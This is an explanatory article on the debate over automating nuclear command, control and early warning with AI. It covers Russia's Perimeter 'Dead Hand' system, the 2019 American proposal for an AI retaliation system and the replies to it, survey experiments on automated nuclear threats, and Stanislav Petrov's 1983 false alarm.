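# The Debate over Automating Nuclear Command, Control and Early Warning with AI

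## How nuclear command works, and what Russia's Perimeter system automates

States with nuclear weapons rely on machines to detect an attack and to carry orders, and on people to decide whether to launch. As artificial intelligence (AI) improves, officers, scholars and governments disagree about how far that division should change. Almost none of them want a machine to start a nuclear war, but they disagree about whether one should be able to retaliate once the leaders are dead, as two American writers proposed for the United States in 2019. They also disagree about how much software should shape what a living leader sees during an alarm. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 did much to spread concern about that influence.

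Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the usual name for the sensors, people, rules and links used to control nuclear weapons. Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects missile launches by satellite and radar, and it includes the staff who judge whether an alarm is real. Most discussions of automatic retaliation start from Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers nicknamed the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union put it into service in the mid-1980s and Russia still has it. People who worked on it disagree about whether it could ever launch without human involvement.

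### From the satellite to the silo

An American missile attack on Russia would first be detected by satellites, whose infrared sensors pick up the hot exhaust of rising rockets. This would happen about 30 minutes before impact, according to Colonel-General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which run the land-based missiles. His 1992 interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Soviet officers did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles towards their targets, about 14 minutes before the first warhead would land. The United States also checks whether satellites and radars agree. This screens out errors from a single type of sensor, but not faults later in the warning system, as Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND Corporation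 analysis. In 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD, the North American air defence command, produced a false warning of attack.

Computers already do much of the assessing. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, lists maximum automation of messages among the design principles of the Russian network. Its designers planned a visual channel through which an operator would evaluate the satellite picture, but later removed it because they reasoned that highly trained people had written and checked the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be in a poor emotional state. The system now sets the threat level by itself. The operator reports on a separate line that a warning has gone out, and may argue that it is a mistake. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives a single target, a group of targets and a massive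 launch as examples of the levels. He thinks it possible that a "massive launch" alarm goes straight to the General Staff and that the lower command centres evaluate it afterwards.

People take over at the General Staff, where the duty officer validates the alarm and sets up a conference call that, by most accounts, includes the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each of the three has a Cheget, the portable terminal better known as the nuclear briefcase, and Ryabikhin reports that permission to use nuclear weapons requires a code from at least two of them. In Podvig's reconstruction, the leaders first send a preliminary command that connects the launch network, which in peacetime is physically incapable of carrying a launch order. Under Soviet procedure, they were then to wait for positive confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before issuing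 the launch order. They could also decide to do nothing, and Podvig suggests that they might have let a single missile, or even a single detonation, pass as an accident.

Once the leaders have decided, the process is automated again. Korobushin said that an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site in the country. Automation also restricts the leaders. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, nobody could issue a launch order until the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, officers at the central command post would have had to generate that signal by hand, on the orders of both the leader and the defence minister, so the leader could not launch one alone.

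American early warning similarly divides the work between machines and people. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes systems that detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, while human operators interpret the results.

### Second strike, decapitation and launch on warning

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, meaning retaliation with the forces that survive a first nuclear attack. A state can lose that ability even if most of its missiles survive, because a decapitation strike targets its leaders or the communication links they need to order retaliation. One remedy is launch on warning, in which leaders launch on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. This protects the missiles but depends on the sensors being right. Barrett distinguishes it from launch under attack, which also comes before the expected damage but requires more evidence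 from more independent sensors, and so carries less risk of a false alarm.

Sources disagree about which of these the Soviet Union had chosen. Podvig writes that a high-level commission in the late 1960s considered launch on warning but preferred to ride out an attack in hardened silos. Soviet radars were on Soviet territory and detected incoming missiles late, and satellites would not have added much time for a decision. In the early 1980s the military began preparing to launch during an attack, but only after the first detonations. Korobushin, who was responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, said instead that the main objective was to be able to launch as soon as enemy launches were detected, and that his side had achieved it. The 2001 chapter also treats launch on warning as the main Soviet option. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing a capability with a plan, since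 Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed launch on warning. Russian doctrine has mentioned the option since 2020, when Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" of a ballistic missile launch against it or its allies. Podvig suspects the wording is there partly to keep an attacker uncertain.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

Most of the automation described so far runs on fixed rules. Engineers specify a condition, such as a radar track that matches a satellite detection or a dead telephone line, and the machine acts when it is met. Other engineers can read the rule, test it and list at least some of the ways it might misfire.

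In machine learning, by contrast, engineers give a program many examples and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts them correctly. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it can be very hard to understand. Agahi mentions software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Missile tests supply plenty of examples for that task, but there are no examples of a large nuclear attack and few of the crises that might precede one. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) adds that states keep much of the history of nuclear close calls secret, so advice from a model built on that history could be biased in ways its users would not notice.

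Popular accounts tend to lump the two kinds of automation together as AI. Perimeter's design dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and all the detailed accounts of it describe a short checklist.

### Why Soviet planners wanted a dead hand

Soviet planners feared an American first strike. Korobushin said so repeatedly, and *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that virtually all the Soviet interviewees believed the United States was preparing one. A command system that ran through a handful of people in Moscow was an obvious target, and American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe increased the danger. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* (Beudot), a student paper that draws heavily on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, puts their flight time to Moscow at six minutes. Vitalii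 Katayev, who worked on defence in the Communist Party's Central Committee, argued that the missiles could only be meant for the leadership, because most Soviet missile silos lay beyond their range. Korobushin had boasted that his system would still work if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide, but a Pershing strike would have given them less time than that.

Beudot dates the start of work on Perimeter to 1974. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist in the rocket forces, later had the job of perfecting what West Hawaii Today (2012) called "a troubled system, partially automatic".

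The planners considered a fully automatic version. As the 2001 chapter describes it, the supreme commander would have switched Perimeter on at the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop arrived within a set period, the system would have launched its rockets and sent the order to retaliate. The commander would have had to act to prevent retaliation, rather than to start it as in the ordinary procedure. This appealed because he could cancel everything if the alarm proved false. But the order to stop might not get through, and the planners rejected the scheme with that danger in mind. Podvig cites Soviet documents on a related idea from the 1980s, in which Moscow would have switched on the automatic mode during a crisis and told its adversary, but too few of the leaders supported it.

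The United States addressed the same fear by relying on people instead of sensors. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are nearly the same as Perimeter's.

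### How Perimeter works

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair's later reconstruction, the General Staff sent an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a special radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a communications rocket, a modified SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to the test range on Kamchatka. Perimeter entered service in 1985 according to Beudot, or in 1986 according to Ryabikhin, who cites the Russian defence ministry's website.

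Perimeter is off in peacetime. Asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, Korobushin replied that it "is to be activated only during a crisis". To activate it, the leadership gives a central or reserve command post advance permission to retaliate, probably at the same time as the preliminary command. Sensors then look for the light, radioactivity, ground shock and sudden rise in air pressure that a nuclear explosion produces. Other devices test the communication lines to the leadership, and if a line still works, retaliation remains the leadership's decision. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for *Wired*, told KPBS (2009) that if the lines are dead, authority skips the whole chain of command and falls to "some junior official in a bunker".

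If the bunker crew gives the order, command rockets launch from hardened silos or mobile launchers. They carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, and for 20 to 50 minutes they broadcast the launch order and its authorisation codes over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews, who may be dead. According to the 2001 chapter, Russia had by then replaced the original command rockets with modified SS-25 missiles.

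### Who makes the last decision

The strongest statement that Perimeter was automatic comes from Korobushin, who said in 1992 that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Blair wrote in 1993 that thousands of warheads could launch automatically if the top commanders were killed. Both were well placed to know, since Korobushin had run the control systems and Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated Perimeter and had checked key details with American officials. But Korobushin's words are recorded only in an interviewer's notes from a conversation of about an hour, and Blair's article describes a small team in the bunker "to carry out certain mechanical procedures". Blair later called the system semi-automatic.

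Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicts Korobushin's account of a working automatic system. In a 1993 interview with Hines and colleagues, he said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, including its sensors, and that two of his superiors had approved it. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov had little reason to play down his own invention. A third insider, Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had looked into automatic systems but stopped the work because they found them too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya note, however, that several interviewees believed the trigger had gone into service for use in crises.

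Yarynich, who had worked on the system, and Hoffman, a journalist who came to it much later, both describe a human crew at the end of the chain. Hoffman had found the papers of Katayev, who had a "front row seat" in Soviet discussions of the arms race, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. Podvig, working from Soviet documents, concludes that the command system never operated in the automatic mode. The 2001 chapter agrees, but it is not independent evidence because its description of the command system relies mainly on Blair's later work and partly on Yarynich's.

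The evidence suggests that Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger but Soviet commanders declined to use it. Blair in 1993 and Yarynich both described a system with people in the bunker, and disagreed only over whether those people had a real choice. Yarynich thought the officers might refuse, and Beudot quotes him asking "what's the point in doing it if half the globe is already wiped out". Hoffman expected a well-drilled crew to push the button. Podvig considers it unknown how much freedom the crew would have had.

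### Is it still running, and does it use AI?

General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, who had headed the forces' main staff from 1994 to 1996, said that it "is functioning, and it is even improved". Yesin also said it could launch only those missiles that survived the first strike. The blog Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* (2018) translated the report of his remarks and noted that he had not described the sensors or how anyone switches the system on. Two weeks later the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told TASS that those responsible for the control system change it as circumstances require, and that nobody could disclose its algorithms. Between them, the three men vouched for the system and for some modernisation,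 but none of them mentioned AI.

The claim that AI software lies at the centre of Perimeter is less well sourced. Ryabikhin repeats it as "unconfirmed information", right after warning that what outsiders know of the system comes from rumours, mostly in Western media. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, attributes it to "some media reports". Zatsepina, in a study of Russia and AI, expressly makes no claim about whether Russia has put AI into its nuclear decisions. An upgrade since 2011 could have included machine learning, and secrecy would hide it, but there is no good evidence that it did. The phrase "AI software" may only ever have referred to a program that checks sensor readings against a list of conditions.

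### Whether Perimeter made war less likely

The case for Perimeter is that it lets a leader who doubts an alarm wait before launching. Without it, he could start a nuclear war by responding to a false alarm, but if he waits and the attack is real, he may die before he can order retaliation. Launch on warning reduces the second risk but increases the first. With Perimeter, he can give advance permission to retaliate, and someone will do so without him if the attack is real, while nothing follows if no bombs explode. Alexander Zheleznyakov, one of Thompson's Russian sources, said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads", in a *Wired* passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Barrett takes the argument seriously, citing Blair's later work for the view that Dead Hand procedures could be less dangerous than launch on warning. He also reports that Russian analysts have discussed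 developing the system further to ease worries about whether Russia's forces would survive.

The argument that Perimeter relieved Moscow of the need to launch on warning is a good one about incentives, but little evidence shows that the system changed what anyone did. Korobushin praised the Dead Hand, but in the same interview he described a force built to launch before the first warheads landed. If Perimeter had removed the need for launch on warning, one might also expect the option to have faded from Russian doctrine, but it has become more explicit. Podvig's account offers the argument more support, since he thinks the basic practice of waiting for detonations has probably survived.

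Critics object first that Moscow kept the system secret. Johnson sets out the theory of automatic retaliation, which goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. It holds that a threat nobody can call off is more credible than one that depends on a leader's nerve, provided that the other side knows about it. Washington knew very little about Perimeter. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, according to ABC News, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Woolsey had not heard of the system, so it can hardly have deterred him. Secrecy is less of a problem for the other half of the case. Barrett suggests that the system may have been meant mainly to reassure Russian generals, who needed enough confidence in retaliation to give up striking first or launching on warning. They could have that confidence even if the Americans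 were never told.

The danger of a mistaken launch is harder to address. Barrett examines it with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the conditions that would cause it. For Perimeter to cause a mistaken launch, Russia must have a working system, its leaders must believe they are in a crisis and switch it on, the equipment must register a false attack, and the operator must let the launch go ahead. The false attack would consist of an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of the command links at about the same time. A terrorist bomb or a meteoroid could produce the apparent explosion. About eight meteoroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of a kiloton or more, and in October 1990 American satellites detected one over the Pacific that the Defense Department took months to identify. A cyberattack or a technical failure could cut the links.

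Barrett's scenario shows why these events should not be assumed to be independent. If they were, they would coincide extremely rarely, because a meteoroid would have to arrive over Moscow during a crisis just as the lines failed. In the scenario, Russia and NATO are in a standoff, the Dead Hand is on, and heavy traffic and cyberattacks are already disturbing the bunker's communications. Terrorists explode a nuclear weapon near Washington and, two minutes later, another in the Moscow region. The Moscow bomb sets off the sensors and cuts the lines to headquarters, so a single cause satisfies both checks meant to confirm each other. The crisis that led the leaders to switch the system on also makes the rest of the evidence look more plausible.

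Ordinary faults could also disrupt nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Strategic Command and Control*, describes a period when Russia's nuclear briefcases were falling into disrepair and the central command system occasionally dropped into a neutral state in which it could not send orders. Russian officials denied that control was weakening.

In Barrett's scenario, the officer in the bunker has felt the blast, and his console shows a nuclear explosion and lost contact with headquarters. He does not know that Washington has been hit too, the one fact that might make him doubt an American attack. He has an hour in which he can launch and no way to learn more.

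## The 2019 proposal for an American "dead hand" and the replies to it

Soviet commanders appear to have rejected a fully automatic launch system. In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), suggested in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States "may need to develop something that might seem unfathomable", an AI system that could answer a nuclear attack by itself. The essay appeared on War on the Rocks, a website where officers and defence scholars debate policy. The proposal was more radical than its title suggests, but they were less committed to it than most of their critics recognised.

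### Attack-time compression

As Lowther and McGiffin describe it, deterrence depends on an enemy expecting the United States to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its forces to carry it out. Successive generations of weapons have left less time for those three steps, a trend that Lowther and McGiffin call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies under its own power at about five times the speed of sound, might take six minutes, according to Rich Moore, a RAND engineer whom they quote.

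The missiles' whole flight would take six minutes, so the president would have less than that to decide. But the authors acknowledged that these missiles were still in development in 2019. They saw the present danger in stealthy cruise missiles, most of which are slower but fly low and take roundabout routes that radar may miss. Russia could use them to knock out parts of the American command network before the main attack. The problem would then be late detection more than speed. The authors doubted that the existing modernisation programme, expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, would help much, because it mostly replaced old systems with newer versions.

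They considered three alternatives and found a serious drawback in each. The United States could make its second strike much more robust, for instance by moving missiles on roads and railways, so that it could absorb a surprise attack before deciding how to respond, but it would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could instead watch for preparations and strike first when an attack looked imminent, a policy they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could place nuclear missiles near its adversaries' borders, so that those countries also had only minutes to respond, and hope that shared fear would lead everyone to negotiate. They credited this kind of pressure with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but they expected a race for first-strike dominance if even one power, such as China, refused to negotiate.

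Under Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option, the president would approve responses in advance for particular kinds of attack. AI would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it and send the orders. As an example of how such a system might work, they pointed to a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for software that fits separate events into a larger pattern.

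### Beyond Perimeter

Unlike Perimeter, the American system could act without nuclear explosions or a loss of contact with the leadership. It would choose a response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat". Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that it would not necessarily wait for a detonation. It could therefore launch while the president was alive, in contact and still unsure whether the warning was real. That is launch on warning without a person to judge the warning, so "dead hand" is a misleading name. The system would also lack Perimeter's main attraction, which was that it let a leader wait out a doubtful alarm.

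Lowther and McGiffin qualified their proposal. They wrote that AI "is no panacea" and that "its failures are numerous", and conceded that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, whereas nobody can practise nuclear war. They thought AI was perhaps best suited to helping people detect an attack and choose the planned option that met the programmers' criteria, and that even this would ease the time problem only "to a small degree". They also quoted Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, on uses such as better early warning, which leave the launch decision to people. They said that the country's choice of option was "not our primary concern", so long as it confronted the shrinking of decision time.

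The essay contains a modest proposal for decision support and a drastic one for automated launch, and most of the replies were about automated launch.

### O'Brien's reply

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied on the same website in September with *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019). He welcomed AI as an aid to intelligence work. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a nuclear storage site on the Kola Peninsula and later unloading in Cuba. Its analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. Meanwhile, American commanders planned to bomb and invade the island without this evidence that nuclear warheads might be there. Software that matched the photographs at once could have given them that evidence.

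O'Brien first disagreed with Lowther and McGiffin about the weapons. Avangard, a Russian glide vehicle, is launched on a ballistic missile and then manoeuvres towards its target. Over a long route it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning. They would not know where it would land, but they could count how many were coming, and the president would have more time to leave Washington or order a response. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports and coastal cities, but it cannot reach inland targets such as an air base in Nebraska and would struggle to get close to the capital. O'Brien granted that cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could surprise Washington, but they could have done so during the Cold War too, when the government responded by spreading its leaders across several fixed and mobile sites. He thought Russia wanted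 the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, as Vladimir Putin had said in public.

An attacker who destroyed Washington and every silo and bomber base would still face the American missile submarines, some of which are always at sea. That considerably weakens the case for a dead hand, though a surviving submarine may still lack an order to fire. O'Brien's cheaper remedies would partly address that problem. Submarines could carry a Letter of Last Resort, the sealed instructions that British prime ministers write for their submarine commanders in case an attack destroys the government. The United States could also buy more mobile command posts and back-up links, or restore mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One, which would keep the president safely in the air for some extra hours.

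O'Brien then assumed that he was wrong about the weapons and asked whether an automated system would work. Before a crisis, an adversary has a strong incentive to flood American sensors with false data. Once fighting starts, the satellites and networks that carry real data become targets. Unlike a Go player, who can see the whole board, a wartime commander may not know whether an enemy has destroyed a silent sensor or it has broken. If the designers made the system treat silence as a sign of attack, it might launch by mistake. If they made it ignore lost data, O'Brien could not see how it would do better than the people it replaced. He wanted AI to advise but never to decide, partly because nobody can hold a computer accountable, a principle he took from a 1970s IBM training document.

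### Whether the president has to hurry

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea, although his center existed to spread AI through the armed forces. According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), he told a conference that he had read the essay and that his immediate answer was "No. We do not." He described himself as the strongest of advocates for military AI but made an exception for nuclear command, citing the immaturity of the technology.

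Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected on more technical grounds, telling Field that an early-warning program would have to train entirely on simulated nuclear attacks because there are no real ones to learn from. He also doubted that Washington would want such a program, because a state with a secure second-strike capability "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed". According to Field, Lowther and McGiffin replied that a second strike means someone has already suffered a first strike.

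Much of the dispute is about whether a president must respond before the warheads land. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes launch on warning, which may leave leaders only minutes, from other scenarios in which they may have days or weeks. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, published the same month as O'Brien's reply, James Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral and former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a delayed response option that would use the longer timetable to relieve the pressure on the president. Winnefeld would remove the deadline that Lowther and McGiffin would have a machine meet, but his option relies on forces and communication links that can survive an attack.

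Some opponents of the proposal accept its premise that the decision window is narrowing. The title of *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, carried by Reader Supported News, rejects the remedy, but the article says that McGiffin and Lowther "are right about the decision window". Someone can agree with them about this and still think that a president should not have to decide within that window.

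### Lowther's answer and the 2024 sequel

In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (October 2019), Lowther complained that critics had turned the essay into a straw man that they "burned at the stake for heresy". He and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to attract readers to a neglected subject. He repeated that AI was one of four possibilities, all prompted by concern about the command network. Officers distinguish between the network's "thick line", the full set of links available in peacetime, and its "thin line", the few that are supposed to survive an attack. Lowther feared that both might fail before a president had weighed the evidence and given an order.

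This is a better argument than the one about missile speed, because O'Brien's point about submarines does not refute it. It also supports hardening the thin line, and it supports automated launch only if hardening cannot work, which Lowther did not show. He said he disagreed with those who thought the new weapons posed no substantial threat to American retaliation, but he did not address the slowness of glide vehicles or the problem of false data.

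He did answer the objection that AI makes mistakes. He wrote that people also make them, through stress, bias and group-think, and that the world has avoided nuclear disaster by relying on layers of checks rather than perfect individuals. AI would need such layers too. But checks take time, and the proposal was meant for a situation that leaves hardly any.

Lowther also refused to assume that AI's limitations in 2019 would last another "one, five, or ten years", and that judgment has held up well. Horowitz and his colleague Joshua Schwartz firmly oppose automated launch, but in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) they say that recent progress would make a claim to have automated it technically believable. However, more capable software still lacks examples of nuclear attack to learn from, and it still depends on sensors that an enemy can deceive or destroy.

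Lowther expected time pressure to turn "detect, decide, direct" into "decide, detect, direct", with the president deciding before the attack. He thought competition with Russia and China might force the United States into this, whatever its leaders said at the time. In March 2024 he and McGiffin published a second essay in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. That October, *The Evolving Context for Deterrence* (Lowther and Cimbala, 2024) listed hypersonic missiles, which had prompted the original argument, among the new threats facing NATO, along with cyberattacks, drones and anti-satellite weapons.

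### How rare a mistake would have to be

A dead hand might prevent some attacks and might also start a war by accident. The figures in the following example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that the chance of a decapitation strike on the United States is 1 in 10,000 a year, that an automated system would cut it to 1 in 20,000, and that a mistaken launch would do as much harm as the strike. The yearly risk that the system removes is

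1/10,000 − 1/20,000 = 1/20,000.

It therefore lowers the total risk only if it launches by mistake less than once in 20,000 years on average.

The threshold depends on how much the system adds to deterrence. If American submarines already deter nearly everyone whom a dead hand would deter, the system might cut the original risk by only a tenth. It would then be worthwhile only if it caused no more than one mistaken launch in 100,000 years. People also make mistakes, as Lowther said, so the threshold applies to the number of mistaken launches the system would cause minus any it would prevent by avoiding human error.

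To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system would launch by mistake less than once every 20,000 years on average, engineers would have to run it for about 60,000 years without a mistaken launch. They would have to rely instead on simulations, which are only as good as their designers' guesses about what a real attack or a misleading alarm would look like.

### Schelling and the steering wheel

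Another argument for automation concerns the credibility of threats rather than reaction time. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling, whose theory of automatic retaliation came up in connection with Perimeter, thought that a leader could make such a threat more believable by giving up some control. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

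Schelling also imagined two mountain climbers roped together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but can move closer to the edge, where a slip becomes more likely, until the other gives in. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, draw on both images. An automated launcher could work either by removing the leader's choice or by raising the risk of an accident. Johnson, writing for War on the Rocks, describes Schelling's own version as a "little black box" whose response depended only on what the adversary did.

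*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments in Britain that tested whether people react as the theory predicts. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, he announced that AI would launch automatically once Russian early warning detected the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

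The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public, each of whom saw one version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. For that one, the researchers left out the sentences that said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because an automated system might include an override. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of parliament. Because so few MPs were available, the researchers showed each of them both versions, in random order.

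| Effect of automating the threat | 800 adults | About 1,060 adults | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

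The public found the automated threat more believable in both experiments, but it made them clearly more willing to back down only in the first. In that experiment, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying Putin when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. More than four in ten still supported using missiles or aircraft, whether or not the threat was automated.

MPs showed almost the opposite pattern. They put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 per cent whether or not a computer was in charge, yet they were less willing to defy the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with one, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse to back down. Neither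 explanation matches the steering-wheel analogy, in which the other driver swerves because a crash has become more likely.

Automating the threat also had a small effect on MPs. The 2025 version of the study by Schwartz and Horowitz includes a third kind of threat, in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. Compared with this vague warning, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control moved MPs 0.39 points towards backing down on a seven-point scale. Automating the explicit threat moved them only another 0.18 points.

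A real government would also have to persuade its adversary that the system existed, whereas the participants had assurances from two intelligence services. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state would be unlikely to share its source code, because doing so might expose a weakness. They add that if automation did bring an advantage, states would be tempted to claim they had automated without building anything.

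These experiments test coercion, here a state's use of nuclear threats to keep NATO out of a country it has invaded. Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter a nuclear first strike on the United States, where automation has much less to add. NATO has good reason to doubt that Putin would start a nuclear war over Estonia, so a computer that might do it for him makes his threat more credible. Few people doubt that a surviving American president would retaliate for a nuclear attack on American cities. An attacker might hope that neither the president nor the communication links would survive, but none of the three experiments varied that. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves advise nuclear states to strengthen their second strike, the first of three options that Lowther and McGiffin had found too costly.

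## The 1983 Soviet false alarm and the problem of trusting machines

Opponents of automated launch generally want a person to decide. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that they have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. Petrov was right, but it is harder to say what his decision proves about people and machines in general.

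### Five missiles

Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September a siren sounded and his display showed a missile launch from the United States. Four more launches appeared within minutes. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate with nearly all its weapons. He was an engineer who had helped write the system's operating instructions, and he knew the military had rushed it into service. His operators could not see a rocket plume on the satellite's optical picture. Radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because missiles that had just left America would still have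 been far below its horizon. Petrov told David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". In later interviews he put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

The radars later found no missiles, and Soviet investigators attributed the alarm to sunlight. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising rocket would stand out against black space. That night the sun, a satellite and some high cloud lined up so that the glare looked like rocket exhaust. Engineers then added a cross-check with a satellite in a different orbit.

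Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors. Keating writes that he decided not to alert them. Petrov told Hoffman that the computer had reported so many launches so quickly that an alert had already gone to the General Staff automatically, and that he telephoned to say it was false. Petrov's version is more plausible because it fits what is known of the Soviet warning chain, in which the computer sent the alarm and the officer could only dispute it.

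### Whether his report prevented a launch

Petrov believed that colleagues with a purely military training would have reported the attack as real. Blair thought the consequences could have been disastrous. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and the first Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany within weeks. In Blair's view, the whole Soviet system was set up to expect an attack and retaliate quickly.

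Russia's mission to the United Nations denied this in 2006, when an American group honoured Petrov in New York. It said that neither country would consider using nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single warning system. Moscow had an obvious interest in saying so, but Podvig's reconstruction of Soviet procedure supports the claim. He thinks the leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before launching. Even officers who wanted to launch earlier expected radar to confirm the satellite warning first.

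A different report from Petrov would therefore probably not have caused a launch by itself. It might have led the General Staff to wake Yuri Andropov, the seriously ill Soviet leader, and the leadership to connect the launch network while everyone waited several minutes for the radars. Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a war, because that depends on what a frightened leadership would have done in those minutes.

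### What his judgment proves

The usual argument is that Petrov used context the computer lacked. The computer had a rule for recognising rocket exhaust but none for judging how a nuclear war would plausibly begin. Agahi argues similarly that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military background needed to decide whether the launch is a threat.

Petrov distrusted the warning system because it was new and he knew its faults. A later officer whose system has been right for twenty years has no such reason for distrust, and may try to explain five missiles on the display in terms of American strategy when the sensor is at fault. Improving the system could therefore remove one of the things that made Petrov a good check on it.

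But this is a single case, and people remember it because of how it ended. An officer who dismissed the alarm out of panic, or because he could not face the alternative, would have made the same telephone call and earned the same reputation. Petrov was close to guessing, by his own estimate. He also used the context selectively. The airliner, the Pershings and the state of relations with Washington made an attack more believable that month, and an officer who gave more weight to politics might have decided the other way.

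Better technology might have rejected the alarm without him. Agahi describes how AI software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, combine satellite data with other sensors, or look for unusual readings that point to a faulty instrument. Any of these might have caught a reflection off a cloud. The cross-check that Soviet engineers added afterwards did not need AI. However, nobody had anticipated the 1983 error, and such tools work best on the kinds of error that somebody has foreseen.

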